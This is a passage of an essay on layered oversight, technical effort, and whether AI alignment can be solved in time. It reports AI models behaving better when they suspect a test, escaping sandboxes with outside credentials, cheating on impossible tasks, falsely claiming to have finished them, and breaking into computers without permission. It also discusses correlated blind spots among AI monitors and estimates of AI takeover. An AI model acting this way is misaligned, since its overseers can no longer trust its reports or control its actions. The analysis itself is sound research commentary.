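On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin instead signalled pilots to launch nuclear-armed fighters. They were already taxiing when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, a radar station in New Jersey mistakenly reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida, because operators were running a test tape of such an attack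 just as a satellite came into view.

Some of the dangers came from the safeguards. The military had hurriedly turned the New Jersey radar towards Cuba to provide extra warning. In 1968 a bomber with four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American radar base at Thule, Greenland. It had been circling there so that its crew could check whether the base still existed if contact was lost. If the plane had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have seen what looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

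Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that officers often hid or played down mistakes to protect their units, which limited what others could learn. But the near misses he studied partly support the case for layers, because separate sources of information stopped the errors from spreading. An officer who knew that the Duluth alarm was false stopped the planes, and no second source confirmed the New Jersey report.

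In a 2004 article, Sagan described three ways in which adding safeguards can backfire. The safeguards can share a cause of failure or create a new one. People can relax because they expect someone else to catch a mistake. Managers can also take more risk because of the extra protection. For example, a company might release a model sooner because an auditor will check it.

### How the layers of AI oversight overlap

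AI agents can interact with software in ways their developers did not expect, and can do damage before anyone reads an alert. They therefore have both of Perrow's properties, complex interactions and tight coupling, to some degree. Developers can loosen the coupling, for example by limiting what agents can access or by waiting before they use a new model to build the next one. This gives the other layers of oversight time to work, but doesn't make them independent of each other.

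A company's safety team, its auditor and a government institute may all use the same tests, or tests built in the same way. If a model detects the tests and behaves better during them, all three will get the same reassuring result, and their agreement will add little evidence that the model is safe.

The layers also draw on the same small group of people. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the organisation from which METR grew, and went on to the US government's AI standards centre before joining the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. Such experience is valuable and rare. But specialists who learned the same methods from each other may overlook the same dangers, and they may hesitate to criticise a possible future employer.

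Because developers supply most of the evidence, a board committee, an auditor and an agency could all read the same risk report and miss what its writers left out. The right to see any record helps an auditor only if they know what to request. FAA staff, for example, had little chance of asking about a 10-second simulator test that nobody had mentioned.

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade and monitor other models, because there is too much output for people to read. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap, after adjusting for the overlap expected by chance. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. More capable models also made more similar mistakes. The study predates today's leading models, so the size of the effect may have changed. If the trend has continued, AI checkers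 have become less independent as they have improved.

A weaker checker can be the better choice if its misses overlap less with the developer's. Suppose a developer's own tests miss 10 percent of dangers. One AI checker misses only 5 percent, but the developer's tests miss all of those too, so 5 percent get through. Another checker misses 30 percent, independently of the developer's tests, so only 3 percent get through both.

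The techniques that developers use to align models can also fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions in which they might fail. The three that are easiest to add to current training teach a model through human ratings, AI ratings, or a supervisor weaker than the model. All three could fail under five of the seven conditions, such as when a model learns early to fake good behaviour or when its work is as hard to judge as to produce. A more promising pair combines debate between AI systems, which might expose a deceptive model, with direct changes to a model's internal representations. These two shared only one weakness, which is that a model may apply its safety training badly in new situations. These assessments are Dung and Mai's tentative judgements, not experimental results.

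### Separating the layers

Each way of making the layers more independent has a cost.

| Separation | Overlap it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators write their own tests and keep them secret | Shared tests | Duplicated work, and results that are hard to compare |
| Evaluators read raw logs and talk to staff in private | Reliance on the developer's reports | More people who could leak secrets |
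| Agencies hire from other fields and limit moves to and from developers | Shared training and career interests | Less expertise in frontier AI, and higher pay to attract staff |
| A public body chooses and pays the auditor | Shared commercial pressure | A levy or public money, and perhaps a worse match of skills |
| A different developer's model does the monitoring | Shared blind spots | Exposure of private data to a rival, and perhaps a weaker monitor |

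Separation between rival companies' models may achieve less than it appears to, because the companies train them on much of the same text by similar methods. Completely separating overseers would also be a mistake. At the FAA, groups that did not talk to each other each knew part of the truth about MCAS. Overseers can avoid this problem by reaching their judgements separately and then comparing the evidence.

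Institutions can measure how often two layers of oversight miss the same flaws before an accident happens. Suppose a regulator secretly plants 200 flaws in test versions of a model, and the safety team and the auditor each miss 20. If their misses were independent, about two flaws would get past both. If ten get past both, the two layers share a weakness, and the regulator can look for what those ten flaws have in common. This exercise takes skilled staff and the developer's cooperation. It also covers only the kinds of flaw that somebody has thought to plant, so a danger nobody has imagined could still pass every layer.

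## When concentrated effort solves a technical problem

Overseers can delay a dangerous technology while engineers look for a way to make it safe, but the delay is useful only if the engineers find one. Many plans for governing such technologies, including plans that depend on AI alignment, assume that enough money, talent and time will produce a solution before people need it. Defenders of this assumption often cite the atomic bomb and the Moon landing.

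### Three claims in one premise

Concentrated effort can solve a technical problem only if a solution exists. No budget will produce a perpetual motion machine, because the laws of physics rule it out. People must also be able to find the solution. Fermat's last theorem was provable all along, but mathematicians searched for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994. Finally, the solution must arrive in time. Covid-19 vaccines reached the public in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but about 1.5 million people had already died.

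Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a problem has a solution. If it does, there is an 80 percent chance that people will eventually find it, and if they find it, a 50 percent chance that they find it in time. The probability that they solve the problem in time is then 36 percent (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). A person can therefore be confident that a problem is solvable and still expect that people won't solve it in time.

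### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. American scientists feared that Germany was working on one, and President Roosevelt gave the project final approval in December 1942, four years after the discovery of nuclear fission. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) puts the cost at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The original estimate, which covered spending only to 1944, was $148 million.

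Nobody knew which route to a bomb would work, so the project funded work on two fuels, enriched uranium and plutonium. This proved wise in 1944, when the scientists found that their simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium. They had to develop a harder one while work on the uranium bomb continued. They successfully tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945, within three years of the project's start. But the project had been prompted by a race with Germany, which had already surrendered and whose scientists had never built a working reactor.

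In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a person on the Moon and returning them safely before the end of the decade. Apollo 11 did so in July 1969. The programme cost $19.4 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, and took 2.2 percent of federal spending in its peak year.

Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, so although a landing is known to be possible, NASA has to rebuild the ability to do it. Under its Artemis programme, NASA plans to test landers in Earth orbit in 2027 and land a crew in 2028 (NASA, 2026). It is paying SpaceX and Blue Origin to develop competing landers and will choose between them after testing, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). Artemis has also been wasteful. Dinner (2026), in *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*,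 describes steep cost increases and delays on equipment that NASA may never use.

### The war on cancer

In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer. He called for the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" (National Cancer Institute, *National Cancer Act of 1971*). Some campaigners hoped for a cure by the country's 200th anniversary in 1976.

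Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. Nixon (1971), in *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971*, gave the programme's budget for the year as $337.5 million. To avoid bureaucratic delay, the act let the president appoint the National Cancer Institute's director and receive its budget request directly. Nixon had been more careful than his slogan suggests, warning in May that money alone would not be enough and that experts considered medical research "notoriously unpredictable" (Nixon (1971), in *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program*).

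The institute's budget has since grown to about $7 billion a year. There is no general cure, partly because cancer is hundreds of diseases with different causes. But the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026) shows large gains. About 70 percent of American patients now survive at least five years, up from half in the mid-1970s. Five-year survival can rise just because doctors diagnose patients earlier, so the death rate is better evidence. It peaked in 1991 and had fallen 34 percent by 2023. The society still expects cancer to kill 626,140 Americans in 2026.

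Research on treatment accounts for only part of the progress against cancer. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) attributes most of the 4.8 million deaths averted since 1991 to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. In 2024, researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated that prevention and screening accounted for 80 percent of the deaths averted from five common cancers since 1975. Much of the gain came from persuading people to stop smoking rather than from a cure.

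### Controlled fusion

Fusion, the process that powers the Sun, joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. Scientists have tried since the early 1950s to control the process well enough to generate electricity. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference that someone would find a method within two decades.

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, delivered about 2 megajoules of laser light to a fuel target and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from it. Only one machine has passed this milestone, according to Shankland's *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026). The result is still a long way from a power plant, because the lasers drew about 422 megajoules of electricity, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). The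 fusion energy was less than 1 percent of that.

The largest public project is ITER, a reactor that more than 30 countries are building in southern France. Its planners first expected to start experiments around 2016. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026) reports that the date is now 2034 and that the latest delay will add about €5 billion to the cost. But in July 2026 workers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months ahead of the revised schedule (World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026)).

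Private fusion companies promise faster results. They raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026 and $14.24 billion over six years (World Nuclear News, *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*, 2026). Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the company Shankland writes for, expects its test machine to produce net fusion energy in 2027 and a power plant to follow in the early 2030s (Zawya, *Fusion could anchor future clean energy mix, says CFS CEO*). Steven Cowley, who directs a fusion laboratory at Princeton, told the Financial Times that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it uses by the late 2030s. He expects about ten years of testing after that, which would put commercial plants around the middle of the century.

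| Effort | Goal | Cost | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | An atomic bomb | $22 billion in 2008 dollars | Success in July 1945 |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | A Moon landing by the end of 1969 | $98 billion in 2008 dollars | Success in July 1969; no landing since 1972 |
| War on cancer, from 1971 | A cure | $337.5 million in the first year, about $7 billion a year now | Death rate down 34 percent from its peak; no general cure |
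| Controlled fusion, from the early 1950s | Affordable electricity | Decades of public money, plus $14.24 billion raised privately in six years | Net energy from a fuel target; no power plant |

### Why money does not explain the difference

The US government spent more on energy research than on Apollo, but it spread the money over 35 years and many technologies. Stine puts the total from 1974 to 2008 at $118 billion in 2008 dollars. Annual spending on energy research never exceeded 0.1 percent of national income, while Apollo and the Manhattan Project each reached 0.4 percent.

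The goals also differed. The bomb just had to explode, and the government was its only customer. An energy technology has to be clean, reliable, and cheap enough for companies to buy. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who say that neither project needed large numbers of people and firms to adopt what it built. A fusion reactor that worked perfectly but produced electricity at ten times the usual price would still fail commercially.

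The economist Richard Nelson examined this unevenness in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977). The title refers to a common complaint at the time that a country able to reach the Moon should be able to fix its poorest city districts. Nelson agreed that politics and poor organisation were part of the explanation, but argued that in some fields nobody knew how to do much better, and more money would not help much until somebody did. *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) found the same pattern decades later. Medicine had learned to prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill people, while methods of educating children had hardly improved.

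### Three rules for technological fixes

In December 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar, proposed three rules in the journal *Nature* for predicting when technology will solve a social problem:

1. The technology itself must contain most of the link between cause and effect.
2. People must be able to judge its results by clear criteria that few would dispute.
3. Research should improve a standardised technical core that already works.

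The main example in *Three rules for technological fixes* is the contrast between childhood vaccination and teaching children to read. A measles vaccine works in much the same way whichever nurse gives it, and doctors can count the cases it prevents. Researchers can start from a vaccine that works and make it safer or cheaper. How well a reading method works depends on the teacher, the school and the child's home. If it succeeds in one school and fails in another, researchers may not be able to tell why.

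The rules fit Apollo well, because engineers already had working rockets and a landing would be unmistakable. They also help explain cancer's uneven record. Surgeons could already remove many tumours in 1971, but researchers did not have a standard treatment to improve for every type. Much of the hope for progress rested on the idea that viruses caused cancer, but they turned out to cause only a minority of human cancers.

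Fusion is a harder test of the rules. A reactor would contain the link between cause and effect, and its output is easy to measure, but more than 70 years of work have not yet produced a commercial plant. The third rule explains some of the delay. Physicists can heat and confine the fuel, but nobody has a standard reactor wall that survives years of radiation. Many designs also need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and a commercial plant would have to make at least some of its own, a process researchers have demonstrated only in the laboratory. This explanation is somewhat circular, since a problem that lacks a working core is almost by definition hard. The rules are more useful for identifying bad investments than for predicting how long promising ones will take.

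### Weinberg on what technology can fix

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had been more optimistic. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, credits him with coining the term "technological fix" in 1965. Weinberg argued that a social problem exists because many people behave in a harmful way, and that persuading them all to change is slow, while a technical solution needs far fewer decisions. Safer cars, for example, prevent deaths even if people keep driving badly.

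Weinberg (1966), in *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, conceded that the government's great projects had not been a random sample of problems. Officials had to judge each problem worth solving and solvable before they started. The successes therefore show what concentrated effort can do when experts already have good reason to expect a solution. They are much weaker evidence about a problem that people must solve because the danger is great, whether or not it looks solvable. The government had also spent about $1 billion on a nuclear-powered aircraft before learning that it was too difficult to be worth pursuing.

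One of Weinberg's forecasts shows that technical feasibility does not guarantee success. He calculated that the energy needed to desalt 1,000 gallons of seawater could cost as little as half a cent, when Los Angeles was paying 20 to 25 cents for that much fresh water. A solution was clearly physically possible, and Weinberg had "little doubt" that huge nuclear desalting plants would appear on many dry coasts within 10 to 20 years. Effort did produce large desalination plants, but they spread more slowly than he predicted, and most now push seawater through membranes using electricity from non-nuclear sources.

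In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) also accepted that technological fixes are often incomplete and can create new problems. He thought their greatest value might be to buy time for social change.

### Questions that science can ask but not answer

A different obstacle is that science cannot answer some factual questions, even when scientists can state them precisely. Weinberg called these questions trans-scientific in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). His main example was whether a small dose of radiation, 150 millirems, raises the mutation rate in mice by the half a percent predicted from results at higher doses. He calculated that a direct test would take about 8 billion mice at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and 195 million even at 60 percent.

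The chance of a catastrophic reactor accident was another example. A probabilistic risk assessment might put it at 1 in 10 million a year, but that figure would leave out any failure that nobody had thought of. To check the figure directly, engineers would have to run about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

Trans-scientific questions make it hard to know when a safety problem has been solved. The Manhattan Project's scientists could find out whether their bomb worked by detonating one. A team that must show that a disaster will almost never happen has no comparable test, so it may stop too early or keep working long after it has succeeded.

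A reply in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet. Better tools can make the second kind answerable. For example, researchers who read a mouse's whole genome can now count its new mutations directly, so they would need far fewer animals. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for listing every way a complicated machine might fail.

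### Why more people may not help

Suppose a project would take one team ten years. Six years of the work can be divided among several teams, but the other four have to be done in order because each step depends on the one before. Two teams would take seven years (4 + 6/2) and ten teams would take 4.6, but no number of teams could finish in less than four.

Many of these ordered steps consist of waiting. Doctors who want to know whether patients survive for five years after a treatment have to wait five years. Fusion engineers who want to know how a wall ages have to expose it to radiation for a long time. At ITER, tests in 2021 found leaks in the cooling pipes of a heat shield. Managers decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and had to lift out a section of the reactor already installed. More physicists could not have shortened that job much.

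New staff can even slow a project down. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop work to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, and a team of 50 has 1,225.

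Extra money helps most when it pays for separate attempts, as when the Manhattan Project pursued both uranium and plutonium as bomb fuels. If each approach has a 30 percent chance of working, independently of the others, at least one of three will succeed about 66 percent of the time. But if all three rely on the same mistaken idea, they will fail together, as layers of oversight can when they share a flaw.

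Faster testing can help too. NASA's chief, Jared Isaacman, said in October 2026 that the agency would not "delude" itself that more time and money, with fewer flights, would make its work safer (CNN, *'The most complicated launch campaign ever'*, 2026). His argument is persuasive for rockets, because engineers learn a great deal from each flight and can recover from a failed test, but it would be a poor rule for a technology whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

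### How much to learn from years of failure

A simple model shows how confidence in a solution should change when people keep failing to find it. Suppose a problem is solvable with probability p, and solvable problems yield at a constant rate r a year. The chance that a solvable problem is still unsolved after t years is e^(−rt). An unsolvable problem is always still unsolved. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the problem is solvable after t years without success is:

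pe^(−rt) / (pe^(−rt) + 1 − p)

Suppose that experts begin 90 percent sure that a problem is solvable, and expect a solvable problem of this kind to take five years on average (r = 0.2). After ten years without success, their confidence should fall to about 55 percent. If they had expected it to take 20 years on average (r = 0.05), the same ten years should lower their confidence only slightly.

| Years without success | Probability it is solvable, r = 0.2 | Probability it is solvable, r = 0.05 |
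|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.77 |

In practice nobody knows r, which changes what experts can infer from failure. Suppose they think it equally likely that a solvable problem of this kind takes 5 years on average or 50. After ten years without success, they should still be 81 percent sure that a solution exists, but the chance of finding it within the next five years falls from 33 percent at the start to 14 percent. Long failure may therefore be better evidence that a solution will come late than that none exists, which seems to be the case with fusion.

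The model leaves out several important things:

- **Effort.** It counts years, but a year with 10,000 researchers is better evidence than a year with ten.
- **Partial progress.** It treats every unsolved problem alike, although cancer researchers have saved many lives without a general cure.
- **Discoveries elsewhere.** The rate can jump, as it did for powered flight once engineers had light petrol engines.
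- **False success.** It assumes that people recognise a solution when they find one, which may not be true of a trans-scientific question.

### The case for trying anyway

Experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. In October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers flew that December. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". A team in Chicago had a working reactor nine years later. Bob Mumgaard, who runs Commonwealth Fusion Systems, makes a similar claim about fusion, saying his company is turning the impossible into the "inevitable" (Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*).

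These stories are a biased sample, since people retell the predictions that turned out to be wrong and forget failures such as the nuclear aircraft. A better argument for optimism is that pessimism can stop people from trying. If nobody works on a problem, r is zero, and another decade without a solution is no evidence that it is unsolvable. Supporters of fusion have some grounds for making this argument. A 1976 US government plan estimated that an all-out effort could produce a demonstration reactor by about 1990, while much lower funding might never produce one. Congress set a target of 2000 in a 1980 law but did not provide the money.

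An attempt to solve a technical problem can be worthwhile even when it will probably fail. If a solution would be worth $1 trillion and the search costs $20 billion, the search pays for itself on average if it has more than a 2 percent chance of success. But a 2 percent chance is far too low to justify building something that is safe only if the search succeeds. A government can pay for the search and still block the technology until the solution works.

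## Whether enough effort will make advanced AI safe

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, led the team. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that July, but the team lasted about ten months.

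### The Superalignment team

In 2023, developers aligned models largely by having people rate their answers. This method stops working once people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use vast computing power to scale up its work. The team would check the system by automatically searching for bad behaviour and suspicious internal processes. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

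OpenAI acknowledged that it might fail but was "optimistic that a focused, concerted effort can solve this problem". It would consider the problem solved only when the evidence convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety. If the evidence fell short, OpenAI hoped that its findings would help everyone "plan appropriately". It did not commit in the announcement to stop building more capable systems in that case.

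Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received close to 20 percent. One said nobody had defined the promise, which could have meant equal amounts each year or very little until the fourth year. Senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. Most of the sources said the shortage grew worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but one said it had existed from the beginning.

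Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. Sutskever left on warmer terms and said he was confident the company would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial" (Fortune, 2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). They wanted to rely more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the computing power.

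This episode tested OpenAI's commitment much more than whether effort can solve alignment. The team had little more than a fifth of its planned time and far less than its promised computing power. Suppose someone was initially 90 percent sure that the problem was solvable and expected a solution to take four years on average at full effort. By the updating rule for years of failure, ten months without success would lower that confidence only to about 88 percent, even if the team had received everything it was promised.

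The team's end is more informative about institutions. A plan that relies on years of safety research also relies on a company to keep paying for it while its products need the same chips. A promise of computing power would be easier to enforce if it specified an amount for each quarter and required the company to report to the board what the team received.

The four years OpenAI gave its Superalignment project would have run until July 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI's current chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI still intends to build an automated researcher and use it to work on alignment.

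### Amodei, his critics and the advocates of a halt

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that the risk from advanced AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero. He opposes a general pause but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

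Amodei also thinks that extra time is more useful now than it was in 2023. Models at that time were too simple to deceive or cheat in any significant way, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn plenty from today's models. Amodei believes that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gained a year or two before models reached critical abilities and developers spent that time on alignment.

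The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He agrees that carelessness can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build far more powerful AI safely, or how the company would find out if it could not. Good maintenance keeps an airliner safe because engineers already know how to design one that flies. Mowshowitz doubts AI developers have the equivalent knowledge about superintelligence.

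Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, also thinks that none of the available fixes can yet be relied on (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he thinks developers should probably slow down now. He also leads a research centre working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely.

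Scher and colleagues, who advocate an international halt, argue that developers are "not on track" to solve alignment before somebody builds superintelligence. They cite easier problems that developers have not solved. Users can still trick leading models into ignoring their safeguards, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. They expect much harder problems to appear only when AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. They would therefore prohibit superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers have solved the critical problems, while preserving current uses of AI.

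None of these people claims alignment is impossible. They disagree about whether researchers will find a solution in time, and whether anybody will be able to recognise it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports a similarly wide range of opinion among specialists. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, who directs a programme at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try".

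Greenblatt's claim is hard to test because nobody has tried to make advanced AI safe with an effort on the scale of Apollo. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the British institute AISI, and described the fund as one of the largest dedicated efforts to support independent alignment research. The fund is only part of the total, because developers also do substantial research of their own.

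### What the tests of 2026 show

The most encouraging recent figures come from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

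This is a large improvement within a few months on a kind of misbehaviour that had caused real break-ins. But the newest model also stated more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test.

Suspicion of being tested probably does not explain all of it. Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2 and still used outside credentials or files in only 3.3 percent of scenarios. Anthropic had tested this more directly on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by suppressing the internal patterns associated with recognising a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misbehaviour then rose in some cases, but that the model remained at least as well aligned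 as its predecessors.

A model that misbehaves less often can still be more dangerous. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one but does 20 times as much damage each time, the expected harm doubles. In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. The company compared it to a skilled mountain guide, who is careful but leads climbers to more dangerous places.

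Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more optimistic than ever. In *Alignment is not solved*, he says fairly simple changes to training reduced some kinds of misbehaviour almost to zero during 2025. But he says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once models act in ways that people cannot follow, developers will have to improve a test score that they cannot inspect and do not fully trust.

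Pachocki explains why success on current models may not carry over to more advanced ones. One common method rewards a model when its actions fit written principles. This works well on average, but it depends on which situations the training covers. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents obeyed a rule against manipulating people but broke into computers without permission. Another method draws on the human values that a model absorbs from its training text. If developers then train the model hard enough on difficult goals, it may learn to reinterpret those values to justify whatever achieves the goals.

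Researchers have no satisfactory theory that predicts how a model will behave in new situations, and Pachocki thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. AISI says that alignment is not solved. The tests therefore support Amodei's claim that effort reduces misbehaviour in present systems, but they provide much less support for the claim that it will do so in systems people cannot understand.

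### Why mathematics is easier to check

AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, but this does not show that enough automated research would solve alignment, because solutions to alignment cannot be checked in the same way. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a formal language, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A computer then checks each step and rejects the proof if any of them fails. People still have to confirm that the theorem is the one they meant, but they do not have to trust the proof's author to be careful or honest.

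An AI can try thousands of wrong proofs without doing any harm. Alignment researchers cannot do the same, because nobody knows how to state "this model will do what people intend in every situation it meets" as a theorem. Nor can they safely put a superhuman model in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. They have to study substitutes, such as weaker models and artificial tests, and judge how well the results apply to the real system.

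In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI call such judgements hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and whose results people systematically misjudge. The paper argues that automated research could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work.

Suppose automated researchers propose 1,000 alignment methods, of which ten work. If human reviewers accepted all ten and rejected 95 percent of the rest, they would still accept about 50 that don't work, so about five in six of the methods they accepted would fail. The real result could be worse, because training an AI to win reviewers' approval favours the mistakes they tend to miss.

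AI systems may also claim success when they cannot do the task. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers gave models impossible coding problems. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29 percent of samples. Researchers can catch this in programming by running the code, but they have no equivalent check for a claim that a future model will be safe.

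In most sciences, later work exposes errors. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Their mistake did not endanger anyone, but a developer that wrongly concludes that a superhuman model is safe may release it before anybody finds the error.

### The case for automated safety research

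Supporters of automated research reply that much of alignment can be made measurable. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described an experiment in which nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak teacher stood in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it could have with perfect training.

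Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The copies' best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on new coding tasks. But it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models. Some copies also tried to cheat. One that had to predict whether code was correct ran the code and read off the answer.

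A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude search for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery, in small models. Its best methods worked on tests it had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the best human proposal on all seven problems where experienced researchers had submitted ideas. Claude had an advantage, though, because it could make about 150 attempts and the researchers could not revise their proposals.

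In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, Sonnet's work closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 percent for the version the company released. This is useful evidence for the plan to have each AI system help align a stronger one. But the researchers chose problems that existing tests could measure, and they did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

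Leike argues that people can leave the problem of aligning superintelligence to an automated researcher, provided it is as good at alignment research as they are and they have reason to trust it. They can still read its work because alignment research is their own field. If people could eventually have aligned superintelligence, so could the automated researcher. When a task is hard to grade, people can write detailed scoring rules and have the most interesting results repeated many times.

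This makes the first step easier, but each later step depends on the one before. If every generation of AI has a 95 percent chance of correctly judging whether its successor is safe, and the errors are independent, the chance of ten correct judgements in a row is about 60 percent. Having copies of one model repeat an experiment also adds little if they share a mistaken assumption. Leike himself reports little progress on tasks that are hard to judge, despite much of a year's work on them.

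Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to measure this weakness. Non-experts could supervise an AI on questions that experts can grade, or an AI could redo finished research that was not in its training data. In both cases, researchers would know the right answer and could see how often supervision failed. These exercises could show that a method of supervision was unreliable before anyone depended on it, though they would not prove that a superhuman model was safe.

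### What each form of oversight assumes

Most ways of organising oversight assume that somebody will solve the technical problem.

| Form | What it assumes | What may happen if this is false |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Developers can fix the faults it finds | It reports the same fault before every release |
| Outside auditor | Experts can tell a safe model from a dangerous one | A favourable report gives false confidence |
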